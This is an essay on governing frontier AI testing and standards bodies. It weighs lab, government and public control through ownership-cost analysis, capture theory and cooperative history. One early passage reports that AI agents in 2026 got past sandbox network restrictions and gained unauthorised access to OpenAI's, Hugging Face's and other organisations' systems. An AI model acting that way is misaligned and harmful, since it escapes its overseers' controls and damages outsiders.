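# Who should govern AI labs, standards bodies and shared safety consortia

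## The institutions in question and the four powers that decide who governs them

Frontier labs are the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable AI models. They compete hard with one another, and each mostly decides for itself how to test a new model for danger and whether the results are good enough to release it. During 2026, legislators, researchers and the labs' chief executives have proposed moving part of that work to a shared body that would set safety rules, test models, or both. Whoever designs such a body has to decide who will control it. The labs know the most about the models and can pay for the tests, but they also gain the most if the tests are easy. People outside the industry gain little from easy tests, but they know less and can examine only what the labs let them see.

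The labs' leaders disagree about who should govern them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block model releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan a body with no government oversight.

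### A lab, a standards body, a consortium

A single lab makes models and decides what to train, which tests to run, when to release a model and when to switch one off. Its mistakes can harm people who neither use its models nor build products on them. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions) got past the network restrictions on OpenAI's internal training and security tests. They compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes this account from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established. The paper adds that Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised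 access to the live systems of real organisations. Nobody at those organisations had any say in how the labs ran their tests. These incidents show that labs can harm outsiders, though they are too few to show how often it happens.

A standards body writes specifications and sometimes judges whether products meet them. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared technology projects, announced the Appia Foundation, a standards body that will write testing criteria and evaluation guidelines for AI systems. Its members include model developers such as Google and OpenAI and companies in other industries such as Mastercard and Siemens. OpenAI, in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, expects third parties to check products against standards of this kind. A lab would then use the specifications to learn what it must do, a checker would use them to grade the lab,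 and a firm buying a model would use the grade. If the specifications are lax, they falsely reassure the buyer and its customers. If they are needlessly demanding, small developers probably suffer most, because they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

Different people may control how a test is written and how it is run. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, proposed that scholars expand the two-party model of regulation, with a rule-maker and a target, to include intermediaries who monitor the target, advise it or vouch for it. American states have begun to legislate for AI intermediaries under the name of independent verification organisations. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that a new California law lets a state agency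 designate such organisations without obliging any developer to use one, while Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028. They judge that, for now, the labs largely control the process, deciding what the testers assess, who the testers are, who pays and what the public can read.

Rival labs use a shared safety consortium to agree on good practice, advance research and warn each other about threats. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, for example, do this through a non-profit that they fund and oversee. When a consortium fails, a lab misses a warning that a competitor could have given it, and outsiders may never find out. Lab control is less worrying in a consortium than in a standards body, because a consortium that doesn't judge its members has no verdicts for them to soften. But cooperation between competitors can raise antitrust concerns,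 and Thomas (2026) proposes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress write an antitrust exception for labs that coordinate on safety.

### The four powers

Control over any of these institutions consists of four powers. The first is writing the founding rules, meaning the charter and bylaws that fix the institution's purpose, membership, board and voting. The second is appointing and removing the board, and the third is supplying the money. The fourth is changing the rules later, either by amending the charter or by overriding a safety rule the board has made. The members of a private club usually hold all four powers, but they don't have to.

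Suppose that five rival labs need a testing body. The government writes its charter, which requires it to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The labs elect the board, with one vote each, provide all its funding, and set the budget every year. A regulator must approve any amendment to the charter. In the second year, the staff develop a much better test, but it would delay each release by six weeks, and all five labs oppose it. The labs cannot remove the testing duty from the charter, because the regulator would refuse. But they can elect a board that prefers the old test, or cut the budget until the staff cannot run the new one, and neither step needs the regulator's approval. The body would still meet the charter's requirement to test every model, but it would use a test that finds very little.

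If the regulator appoints the board, the labs still control the budget. If the charter also fixes the fees, the labs lose that control too. But if any four of the five labs can amend the charter by themselves, they can undo the government's provisions whenever they find them inconvenient, however well they are written.

Stakeholder control means that the groups an institution serves or affects choose its board, though the term means little unless it specifies which groups. External design means that people the institution will not govern, such as a legislature, a regulator or appointed experts, write its rules or choose its overseers. The five-lab body combines the two. An outsider wrote its rules, the firms it governs control its board and budget, and amendments are subject to an outside check. A designer therefore has several choices to make, and anyone who calls a body "independent" has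 usually described only one of the four powers. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, six companies that had signed an accord with the Trump administration agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of the month. This arrangement is also mixed, because the companies themselves hire the outside auditors.

Thomas's proposal is useful because he says who would hold each power. He wants a self-regulatory organisation (a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry) supervised by a government agency.

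| Power | The invented five-lab body | Thomas's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Write the founding rules | The government | Congress, by statute |
| Appoint and remove the board | The labs, one vote each | Member labs elect the industry seats. Outside members hold the majority, and each needs the support of most industry members and most sitting outside members. The agency can veto a newcomer, and only the board can remove a member. |
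| Supply the money | The labs, which also set the budget | Companies that sell computing power pay a charge and pass it on to their customers. The agency approves the budget. |
| Change the rules later | A regulator approves amendments | The agency approves every new rule, can impose its own if the body fails to act, and decides how large a developer must be to count as a member. |

Most of the splitting answers a particular worry. Thomas puts the charge on computing power to dilute the leverage any single lab would get from paying the bills. He relies on the board rather than the agency for independence because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent American agencies at will. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a different remedy for political control, letting several governments appoint and remove board members so that no single one dominates. Outside appointers have their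 own interests, so a designer who takes control of the board away from the labs still has to consider who gains it. In the strict sense, an independent board member is someone the governed firms do not employ or pay and cannot appoint or remove. Thomas's outside members, however, could not take their seats without the votes of most industry members. He wants this requirement so that the industry will respect them, but it gives the labs a veto over who the outsiders are.

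### The served and the protected

People use "stakeholder" both for the parties an institution serves directly, such as the labs that submit models and the firms that rely on the results, and for the people it exists to protect, most of whom will never contact it. The interests of these two groups can conflict. Kalkar and colleagues mention a model that one company might use both to draft emails and to screen job applicants. The company is a customer of the lab and uses the test results. The applicants have no such connection to the lab or the results, but bad screening harms them. The parties an institution serves also differ in what they want. Firms that deploy models rarely get enough information from developers to test a model in their own setting, so they have reason to want more disclosure than the labs want to give.

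Thomas's proposal would require foreign AI firms to follow the rules without giving them votes or board seats. He defends this by noting that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing.

The best evidence on whether the people that rules protect need a say in them comes from private schemes that regulate working conditions in poorer countries. Political scientists call these people the beneficiaries, and *The role of beneficiaries in transnational regulatory processes* (2017) adds them as a fourth party alongside the rule-maker, the intermediary and the target. *Does it matter if beneficiaries participate in transnational non-state regulation?*, by Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Kate Macdonald in Risk & Regulation, describes Rugmark, a scheme to end child labour in carpet-making in India, Pakistan and Nepal. Rugmark gave children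 and their parents no clear way to influence the programme. Its Indian branch spent about half of its licence income on monitoring and administration. Parents mostly wanted free schools with teachers who turned up, and food, clothes and books for the pupils, and they were often sceptical of the ban on child labour and the inspections. Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald think that parents in charge would probably have moved much more of the money to schooling and to replacing lost income.

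That is an informed guess about a scheme that never existed. Their Fairtrade example is firmer evidence. Producer organisations held four of the 13 seats on the board of Fairtrade International and used them to win a higher minimum price for coffee, which some managers in consuming countries initially opposed. They also cite a study of the Fair Labor Association, in which a third of the complaints brought by outsiders concerned freedom of association, the right to organise a union, compared with 5 percent of the violations found by the association's own auditors. Some of that gap may reflect what moves people to complain, but it is large, and it suggests that auditors look in different places when they have no workers to guide them.

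The people a scheme protects may want something different from what its designer assumes, and sometimes they want less protection than it offers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect a similar mismatch in AI. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they argue that a regulator would fail to win public trust if it tested for the dangers that worry industry and national security officials but left out jobs, privacy and inequality. Labour schemes don't show how to fix this in AI, because they can rely on existing organisations, such as those of coffee growers, to elect a delegate. The people a future AI system might harm have no membership list, so somebody has to choose who speaks for them, and that choice is part of the power to appoint the board.

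### Performance, legitimacy and capture

Performance is how well an institution does its job: whether its tests find dangerous models, whether its rules prevent harm, and at what cost. Legitimacy is the belief, among the governed or the public, that an institution has the right to make its rules. Dellmuth and Tallberg's *Legitimacy Politics* defines it similarly, as the belief that an institution exercises authority appropriately. A designer needs separate evidence for each, since an opinion poll can't show whether a test works.

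An institution can have either without the other. Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body with industry money as the arbiter of international standards, and good tests alone might not change their minds. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, described the opposite case in 1892. He advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads, because the commission "satisfies the popular clamor" for supervision while the supervision itself is "almost entirely nominal".

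Outsiders will find it especially hard to tell a nominal AI tester from a real one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and when few people can judge the tests, the public will probably judge a tester by what it can see, such as who sits on the board. Legitimacy can also affect how well a tester does its job. Labs currently decide, release by release, who gets access to their models, so a tester they do not accept will have less to test.

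Olney's hope is now called capture, in which a rule-making body comes to serve the firms it governs instead of the people it should protect. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, cite his letter mainly as a caution about evidence. It proves only that one interested lawyer predicted that the railroads could capture the commission, though scholars have cited it for decades as proof that they did. For Carpenter and Moss, capture requires that regulation be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. A critic therefore has to offer a refutable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

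By this standard, having labs on a board is not capture, and neither is a rule that suits them, since a good rule might suit them too. In the five-lab case, the critic would have to argue that the better test was worth a six-week delay, and then show that the labs dropped the test on purpose. That is much easier if the board publishes its votes and reasons. When labs set up a body themselves, it may never have had better rules, so the critic has to judge its current rules against a defended account of what the public needs.

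Carpenter and Moss concede that by requiring proof of intent they may miss real cases of capture, but they accept that risk because they think loose accusations are far more common. Their standard is sensible for a historian, but someone designing an institution can guard against capture without proving that anyone plans it, much as a firm can require two signatures on a cheque without accusing its treasurer of anything.

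They also insist that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with a completely new policy and agency. They suspect that some weak capture is fairly common. If they are right, evidence that labs have bent a safety body in their own favour is a reason to repair it, but not yet a reason to abolish it. Whether to abolish it depends on what would replace it, which for frontier AI might well be each lab checking its own models, with an auditor it hired.

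## Comparing the costs of giving control to each group

To choose between labs, governments and other groups, a designer needs a way to compare the damage each would do in charge. Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, developed one while studying why investors own most large companies but farmers own many grain marketers and lawyers own law firms. In *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006), he argues that ownership tends to go to the group that can hold it at the lowest total cost to everyone who deals with the firm.

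Hansmann uses "patrons" for the people who deal with a firm, including its customers, workers, suppliers and lenders. Its owners are the people with the right both to control it and to keep what it earns after paying its bills. Control means the formal right to elect the board and approve major changes, even if the owners seldom use it. An outsider could own a firm in principle, but the owners are nearly always one group of its patrons. Shareholders are the patrons who supply capital, and Hansmann describes the ordinary company as a kind of cooperative for people with capital.

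Most safety bodies pay no dividends, but the right to earnings still matters because members can take their gains as lower fees, quicker service or easier tests. Hansmann notes that stock exchanges and housing cooperatives have sometimes used the nonprofit form while their members effectively owned them. If labs elected a testing body's board, they would own it in much the same way.

### The procedure

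The first step is to list the patrons. The main patrons of a shared body that tests frontier models are the labs, which submit models and pay fees; governments, which use the results when they buy or regulate AI; and deployers, the companies that build products on the labs' models. Staff and lenders are patrons too, but three groups are enough to show the method.

The next step is to estimate two costs for each group. The cost of contracting is what the group loses by dealing with a body it doesn't own, for example by paying monopoly fees or unknowingly relying on a poor test. The cost of ownership is what the group would lose by owning the body, because it would have to supervise managers, bear risks and reach joint decisions.

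Finally, add up the total for each possible owner and choose the lowest. Write O(j) for the cost of ownership when group j owns the body, and C(i, j) for the cost of contracting that group i bears under that owner. Then:

T(j) = O(j) + the sum of C(i, j) over every group i other than j

The sum leaves out the owners' cost of contracting because the body has no reason to exploit them. Hansmann's formula includes that cost, so it allows for ownership reducing the cost without removing it. C depends on both i and j because a group may fare worse under one owner than another. For instance, deployers might get less information from a lab-owned body than from a government-owned one.

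Giving control to the group that would suffer most without it works only if owning the body would cost every group the same, and these costs differ a great deal between groups.

### What a group loses when somebody else owns the body

Monopoly is the simplest source of contracting costs. American farmers once sold their crops to a few large buyers who could dictate prices, so they set up marketing cooperatives, which now handle a large share of the country's basic crops. Brokers owned stock exchanges for a similar reason. Traders prefer to trade where many others already do, so an established exchange had market power over brokers. When new technology let other venues compete, the major exchanges began to convert to investor ownership. A testing body could have the same power. If every government accepted only its certificate, a lab would have to pay whatever it charged and wait as long as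 it took.

Lock-in does similar harm after a patron has chosen a firm. Bank of America created the VISA card and licensed it to other banks, which had to invest in a system it controlled. Existing and prospective licensees feared that Bank of America would take advantage of them, and their resistance limited the card's growth, so it sold VISA to the banks that used the card. A lab that had built its release schedule around one tester's methods and given the tester's staff deep access to its models would face a milder version of this problem, as would a deployer that had written the tester's grades into hundreds of contracts.

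For a safety tester, the difficulty of judging quality is probably the largest of these costs. Early in the twentieth century, farmers could not easily tell what was in a bag of fertiliser or hybrid seed, and investor-owned producers exploited this, so farmers formed cooperatives to make and sell their own. Investor-owned firms regained the market only when quality became easier to check, partly because of federal disclosure rules. People who rely on a safety certificate have the same problem, since the certificate looks the same whether the test was hard or easy. This cost falls mostly on governments and deployers, because the labs usually have a fair idea of how hard the test was.

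Very long contracts are also risky. A life insurance policy may run for decades, and if it fixes payments in dollars, inflation can make the policy a very bad deal for one side. If policyholders own the insurer, they get back as owners what they lose as customers. A ten-year agreement to test models whose abilities nobody can predict would carry a similar risk, though the parties could sign shorter agreements.

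In *The Ownership of Enterprise*, a review of Hansmann's 1996 book of the same name, Orts lists two more costs from the book. Somebody has to balance patrons' conflicting interests, and many people dislike constant adversarial bargaining. The second cost is hard to measure, but it may matter in testing, where a lab's engineers can volunteer a worrying result or wait for the tester to find it.

In several of these cases, including fertiliser, regulation reduced the cost of contracting without changing the owner. In the United States, only policyholder-owned insurers could sell whole-life policies until states began to regulate insurers' reserves. Rules about fees, disclosure or appeals can therefore protect a group without giving it control of the board.

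### What it costs to own the body

Owners have to supervise managers, and some are much better placed to do it than others. Hansmann's example of good supervisors is franchisees, who run local shops under a shared brand. They know the business, deal with the head office constantly and suffer when it does badly. Labs would have the same advantages in supervising a testing body, since their engineers could tell a weak test from a strong one. Most deployers would lack the expertise and have little reason to acquire it.

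Hansmann thinks supervision counts for less than one might expect. Scattered small shareholders often own large firms even though they supervise managers poorly, while employees, who should supervise them well, rarely do. He concludes that vulnerable patrons benefit from owning a firm mainly because nobody else then owns it, and much less because they can control it tightly. For a safety body, this weakens the argument that labs should elect the board because they would supervise it best.

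Bearing risk is another cost. If a testing body loses a lawsuit or runs out of money, somebody has to cover the loss, and a large lab could do so more easily than a small deployer. Hansmann again doubts that this cost has much effect on who owns an organization. Families own most American grain farms, although the farms need a lot of capital and often depend on a single crop with a volatile price. Large corporations could spread that risk much better, but they have displaced few of the families, who work harder on land they own.

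Joint decisions matter most in his account. Owners spend time informing themselves, arguing and forming coalitions, and may still decide badly. Suppose three owners vote on a change that would earn two of them $1 million each and cost the third $10 million. It passes two to one and leaves the group $8 million worse off. Better-informed owners, or whoever sets the agenda, can also steer decisions in their own favor.

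Both problems shrink when the owners want the same thing, because they have less to argue about and a majority that votes for its own interest also votes for everyone else's. Hansmann argues that groups go to great lengths to get this advantage. Crop-marketing cooperatives usually handle only one crop, although handling several would spread their risks and some of their costs. Many leading law firms used to divide their profits among partners strictly by age, which prevented quarrels over shares but gave nobody a financial reason to work harder. Investor ownership may be so common partly because selling investors identical shares is an easy way to make their interests alike. Two or three owners with different interests can usually negotiate. Among larger groups of owners, Hansmann finds that similar stakes are overwhelmingly the rule, though he admits that nobody has counted systematically.

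Labs would do fairly well as owners by this standard. They are few and all want quick, predictable tests that don't leak their secrets. But they are also rivals, and a lab that releases its models' weights for anyone to download might disagree with the others about what to test. Governments have more to disagree about, including which country's companies should benefit. Deployers' interests also vary, since they range from hospitals to game studios.

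But similar interests can also make it easier to agree on the wrong thing. If all the labs would gain from an easier test, they will readily agree to one. Similar owners may also find it hard to punish one another. Franchisees often own the head offices of hardware and grocery chains but rarely those of fast-food chains. Hansmann suggests this is probably because a fast-food chain has to expel outlets that let their standards slip, and co-owners used to treating one another as equals can't do this reliably.

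### A worked example

In this invented example, a designer estimates the annual costs of a shared testing body. Owning the body would cost labs $10 million, governments $30 million and deployers $40 million. Dealing with a body that somebody else owns would cost labs $25 million, governments $20 million and deployers $15 million.

If the labs own it, the total cost is their ownership cost of 10 plus contracting costs of 20 for governments and 15 for deployers, or 45. If governments own it, the total is 30 + 25 + 15 = 70. If deployers own it, the total is 40 + 25 + 20 = 85. The labs should own it because their total is the lowest.

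When a group's contracting cost doesn't depend on which other group is the owner, as in this example, the designer can compare groups by taking each one's ownership cost minus its contracting cost. Making a group the owner changes the total cost by this difference, which is −15 for labs, +10 for governments and +25 for deployers. Labs are the best owners because they have both the highest contracting cost and the lowest ownership cost.

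In practice, governments would probably lose more by dealing with a body that labs own than with one that deployers own. But their cost under lab ownership would have to rise from 20 to 45 before the total cost of lab ownership reached 70, the total for government ownership. A designer who is unsure of the exact figure but finds 45 implausible can still be fairly confident that lab ownership costs less than government ownership.

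### Adding the people who never deal with the body

So far the example leaves out everyone outside the three groups. If a lenient test lets a dangerous model through, the harm may fall on people who never used the model or heard of the tester, like the organisations whose systems the labs' agents broke into during 2026. Suppose that lenient or careless testing would cost such people 60 a year under labs, 20 under governments and 30 under deployers. The figure for governments isn't zero because they make mistakes and may go easy on their own countries' companies.

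| Owner | Cost of ownership | Other groups' cost of contracting | Total for patrons | Harm to the public | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 10 | 20 + 15 | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Governments | 30 | 25 + 15 | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Deployers | 40 | 25 + 20 | 85 | 30 | 115 |

Governments now have the lowest total cost, at 90, compared with 105 for labs and 115 for deployers. To choose between labs and governments, the designer doesn't need to know the full public harm under either, only how much more of it lab control causes. Without public harm, labs cost 45 and governments cost 70, so governments are the better choice if lab control causes more than 25 of extra harm, and in the table it causes 40.

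Rules that protect the labs would lower that threshold. Suppose a statute capped the body's fees and let labs appeal bad results, which cut their cost of contracting from 25 to 10. Government ownership would then cost the patrons 55 instead of 70, while lab ownership would still cost 45. Lab ownership would become the more costly option once it caused more than 10 of extra harm. Labs that argue for board seats because an outside tester might overcharge them or delay their releases have a legitimate complaint, but limits on fees and delays can address much of it.

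The figure for public harm is by far the hardest to estimate, because most of it may come from a rare disaster. A cost of $60 million a year could represent a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $60 billion catastrophe. On the same assumption, the $25 million threshold corresponds to an increase of about 1 in 2,400 in the yearly chance. Nobody can measure a change that small in a risk this new. Two designers with different views about AI could honestly fill in the same table and choose different owners, but they could at least see from the table that they disagree about this figure.

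Hansmann's formula omits outsiders because it covers only patrons, who have a contract or some other dealing with the firm. The omission matters little when the firm sells seed or hardware, since most of the harm a bad owner can do falls on its customers and suppliers. When Hansmann discusses whether owners should have to pay their company's debts, he limits his analysis to creditors who chose to deal with the company and sets aside people it has injured. He adds that protecting owners from injured people's claims may well be inefficient, and that this protection may survive because potential victims find it so hard to organise. Potential victims of AI have the same difficulty. A designer who wants to count the harm to them has to add it separately, as in the last two columns of the table.

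Hansmann's treatment of governments suggests one way to give outsiders some control. He regards a democratic government as a consumer cooperative for a territory, in which residents jointly own the provider of their local services. If a government runs the testing body, its voters become indirect owners, including those who would never have bought a test or used a model. Foreigners do not become owners, although a model released in one country can harm people in any other.

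Another option is to divide the board among labs, governments, deployers and representatives of the public. Hansmann's evidence counts against this, because firms hardly ever share ownership among many people with different interests, however much those people would lose by being only customers. I would not treat the pattern as decisive for a safety body, though, because competition rewards firms for keeping costs low for their patrons, and a firm can survive even if the decisions it reaches easily harm the public.

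### Bodies that nobody owns

Sometimes the people with the highest contracting costs can't practically act as owners. Hansmann's example is a donor who pays Oxfam to feed famine victims in Africa. The donor can't see whether the food arrived, so an owner who could keep the money would be tempted to send less food. Donors are also too scattered, and come and go too often, to supervise the charity as its owners. The solution is a nonprofit, which can make a profit but by law must spend it on its work rather than pay it to the people who control it. Managers who can't pocket the savings have less reason to cut corners, and Hansmann thinks pride, professionalism and belief in the cause supply much of the remaining motivation to do the work well. He applies the same reasoning to nursing homes, where an unscrupulous owner could save money by sedating the patients.

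The nonprofit form seems to fit a safety tester well, because the quality of a test is hard to see and the people it protects are scattered. But Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, point out that a nonprofit has no shareholders who could vote out a lazy or self-serving manager. In the United States, supervision falls to state attorneys general, who generally lack the staff and the incentive to do it carefully. When they do step in, they may have concerns other than the nonprofit's purpose. The trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company, whose main beneficiary is a school, considered selling its stake and negotiated a $12.5 billion offer. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale, arguing that it could devastate the town where about 6,200 people worked for the company. The trust gave up the sale in 2002.

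Nonprofits can also outlive their usefulness. Hansmann observes that a nonprofit can survive indefinitely while earning nothing on its capital, and that its managers gain nothing by selling it to someone who would run it better. American nonprofit savings banks arose because depositors couldn't trust other banks, and they remained numerous long after regulation and deposit insurance had solved that problem. A nonprofit tester with guaranteed funding could keep running tests that newer models had made worthless.

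Hwang and Lund argue that a sincere purpose can replace some of the missing supervision, because it gives managers a direction, motivates staff, and lets employees and customers object when the organisation strays. One of their examples is Anthropic, which has a trust of independent trustees. They don't claim that nonprofits are generally more efficient, and they doubt that most nonprofits exist because buyers can't judge quality. For example, a nonprofit foundation owns 99.9 percent of Mahle, a German maker of car parts, whose quality buyers can judge.

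*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further, denying that the nonprofit form is a sign of quality at all. Nonprofit managers can't take home the savings from poor work, but they can still enjoy working less, so they have a reason to cheat too, and customers can't tell which nonprofits are honest. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, accepts a version of Hansmann's explanation for nonprofits that serve donors, but argues that those set up to serve customers solve a different problem.

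Ellman's distinction matters for a testing body funded by fees from labs, because such a body looks more like a club for its customers than like Oxfam. The ban on paying out profits would do little to prevent lenient testing, since labs would benefit through earlier releases without receiving any dividends. A designer who chooses the nonprofit form therefore still has to decide who appoints the board and who funds the body.

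### Objections to Hansmann

Hansmann infers costs largely from which kinds of firm survive. This works only if firms can change owners fairly easily and if law, tax and regulation don't favour one kind of owner too strongly. He thinks both conditions hold reasonably well in the United States. *What do capitalists do?* (Willoughby and Fignole, 2025) uses his framework to explain why different kinds of ownership persist, but also criticises it. SciPod's summary of their research lists four objections.

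One objection is that Hansmann offers little evidence that ownership directly affects profits or competitive advantage. He largely concedes this, writing that there is "relatively little rigorous empiricism" on how the costs trade off. Studies of how cooperatives perform are a better source of evidence. Willoughby and Fignole also object that his account is static, since a large cooperative can adopt a stricter hierarchy, or an ordinary company can raise wages to keep its workers, without changing owners. They are right, but a designer can estimate the costs again after such a change, as with the cap on fees.

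Their third objection is that history and law favour some forms over others, so entrepreneurs choose from a few standard structures. Hansmann (1998) does make the law's influence on ownership one of the three main questions in *Ownership Of The Firm*, and in the 2006 chapter he acknowledges that American law has kept investors from owning law firms. He replies in effect that the standard structures are flexible, because people can set up a cooperative under an ordinary business corporation statute. This reply works better for a farm cooperative than for an AI tester, whose possible forms may depend on what a legislature is willing to pass.

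Financing is a more serious problem. Molk (2014) compares founding a cooperative to supplying a public good, because the founders bear the cost while all the members share the benefit. Too few people therefore start one, even where it would serve its members best once it was running. Moisson, Dubois and Tirole (2023), in *The (Ir)Relevance of the Cooperative Form*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model in which free-riding puts cooperatives at a disadvantage against for-profit firms. If these papers are right, a form of ownership may be rare because nobody would pay to start it, so its rarity is weak evidence about its running costs.

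This weakens Hansmann's theory as an explanation of the firms that exist more than his method as a guide to design. A legislature that sets up a testing body can pay the founding costs. Molk suggests subsidies for this reason, and notes that the Affordable Care Act put $2 billion into health insurance cooperatives. The table should still include the founding costs, spread over the years the body is likely to last.

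Willoughby and Fignole's last objection is that the people who could exploit a firm's patrons also want to own it, and may gain ownership before the people who need protection. In AI testing, the free-riding problem would help them. A few wealthy labs can agree to found a body and easily fund it, while thousands of deployers each wait for another to start one, and the public has no way to start one. The plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for their own standards body shows that three rich companies can organise, but it is not evidence that they would be the cheapest owners.

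## Checking the record of cooperatives

Cooperatives, which are owned and run by their customers, workers or suppliers, existed long before Hansmann worked out when users should own an organisation. Their history provides evidence of where this works and where it goes wrong. Economists have compared some of them closely with ordinary companies, and two reviewers have examined one major failure in detail.

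### The rules from Rochdale

In December 1844 a group of tradesmen opened a shop in Rochdale, a town in northern England where machines were pushing skilled workers into poverty. They had about £28 of capital and sold butter, sugar, flour and oatmeal. Earlier cooperative shops had failed, and the founders wrote their rules with those failures in mind. After a year they had 80 members and £182 of capital. By 1900 Britain had 1,439 cooperatives, and Rochdale was the usual model.

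Each rule guarded against a way the members could lose the shop. Every member had one vote, however many shares they held, so a rich member could not buy control. Shares earned a small fixed rate of interest, and the rest of the surplus went back to members in proportion to what they had spent. A member who spent £10 in a quarter when the shop returned 5 percent got ten shillings back. Investors could not profit by overcharging shoppers, because any overcharge went back to those who had paid it. The shop sold at ordinary market prices, which, according to an American version of the rules from the 1880s, disarmed opposition. Open membership kept the founders from closing the list and profiting from later customers.

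The International Cooperative Alliance, the movement's worldwide federation, adopted the Rochdale rules as its own principles in 1937 and revised them in 1966 and 1995. Its *Cooperative identity, values & principles* currently defines a cooperative as an "autonomous association of persons" who jointly own and democratically control an enterprise. The 1995 principles kept open membership, equal votes and limited returns on capital. They also require a cooperative that borrows or makes an agreement with a government to keep control in its members' hands. They only suggest that members hold part of the reserves in common and never divide it. The US Department of Agriculture's 1987 list has three principles, and the department traces both lists to a Rochdale statement of 1860.

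In June 2026 the International Cooperative Alliance was discussing another revision. Under the draft, *ICA Statement on the Cooperative Identity* (2026), the Alliance holds the principles in trust and may renew them through its own democratic process, so the cooperatives that follow the rules also control how the rules change.

Under the fifth of the 1995 principles, cooperatives train their elected representatives. No principle requires members to elect people who already know the business, an omission that hardly mattered in a shop selling basic goods like oatmeal.

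### Seven plywood mills

Some of the best evidence on cooperatives' performance comes from Washington state, where several worker-owned plywood mills competed with ordinary companies that used the same kinds of machines and much the same methods. *Participation and Productivity* (Craig and Pencavel, 1995) covers 34 mills in every second year from 1968 to 1986. Seven were cooperatives, 19 were ordinary companies with a union, and eight were ordinary companies without one. In the cooperatives, each member had one vote, the members elected a board from among themselves, and nearly everyone earned the same hourly wage.

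Craig and Pencavel estimated how much plywood each type of mill would produce from the same inputs. For each type, they estimated a formula linking output to hours of work, logs and the size of the largest lathe, then applied all three formulas to the same mills' inputs. The cooperatives' formula predicted between 6 and 14 percent more output than the others. A simpler estimate, with one formula for every mill and an adjustment for ownership, put the cooperatives 13 to 15 percent ahead of the non-union mills, but the margin of error included no difference. Craig and Pencavel concluded that worker control brought neither major gains nor major losses in efficiency.

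The result depends heavily on the measure of productivity. The non-union mills produced the most per hour of work, but the cooperatives got well over a third more from each log than the non-union mills did. Craig and Pencavel point out that Berman and Berman (1989), who left logs out of their formula, estimated that cooperatives produced about 19 percent less than other mills. A worker who saves wood by taking more time looks unproductive if nobody counts the wood. Judging a safety tester by how many models it clears each month would likewise make careful testing look unproductive.

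Evidence from the mills supports a standard argument for member control, that owners who work side by side will watch one another. Ordinary mills used six or seven supervisors a shift, while cooperatives used one or two. One cooperative quadrupled its supervisors when it became an ordinary company. *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives* (Craig and Pencavel, 1992), an earlier study of the same industry, found that in bad times cooperatives tended to adjust pay where ordinary mills adjusted employment.

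The accident record is much less flattering, and for a safety body it may be the most important thing about these mills. Greenberg, who surveyed them, called the cooperatives "by far the most dangerous places to work" in the industry. Another researcher, Grunberg, thought that part of the gap came from reporting, since members with few supervisors could more easily claim for an injury. But he didn't think reporting explained all of it, and he judged that safety had been a very low priority in the cooperatives, even though members elected the board. Greenberg also suspected that government inspectors visited the cooperatives less often because they assumed that worker-owners would look after themselves.

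Craig and Pencavel suggest that the plywood cooperatives lasted partly because their members were alike. The founders of the first one, in 1921, already knew the trade and shared a Scandinavian background, and later mills copied them. When plywood production moved to the American South, the cooperatives did not go with it. Members were also alike in a Boston taxi cooperative of Jewish immigrants and in the refuse companies that northern Italians ran around San Francisco. People who share values argue less and can shame a slacker more effectively, but they can also be bad at letting others in. The core Italian members of the refuse companies resisted the growing number of Hispanic and Black workers and later faced a class action for discrimination.

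### What selection does to the evidence

Studies that compare cooperatives with other firms compare firms that chose to be cooperatives with firms that did not. Among 100 hypothetical firms, suppose 20 have workers who know and trust one another, and worker ownership would raise their output by 10 percent. In the other 80, it would start quarrels and lower output by 5 percent. If only the 20 convert, a careful study will correctly find that conversion raised their output by 10 percent. If a legislature relies on that study and converts all 100, average output will fall by 2 percent.

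Selection can also make employee ownership appear to improve performance when it does not. NCEO, an American employee-ownership organisation, warns that firms with employee share plans may perform better because only solid firms can adopt them. Selection can bias comparisons against cooperatives too. Several plywood cooperatives began when a private owner gave up on an unprofitable mill, so the workers started with old equipment.

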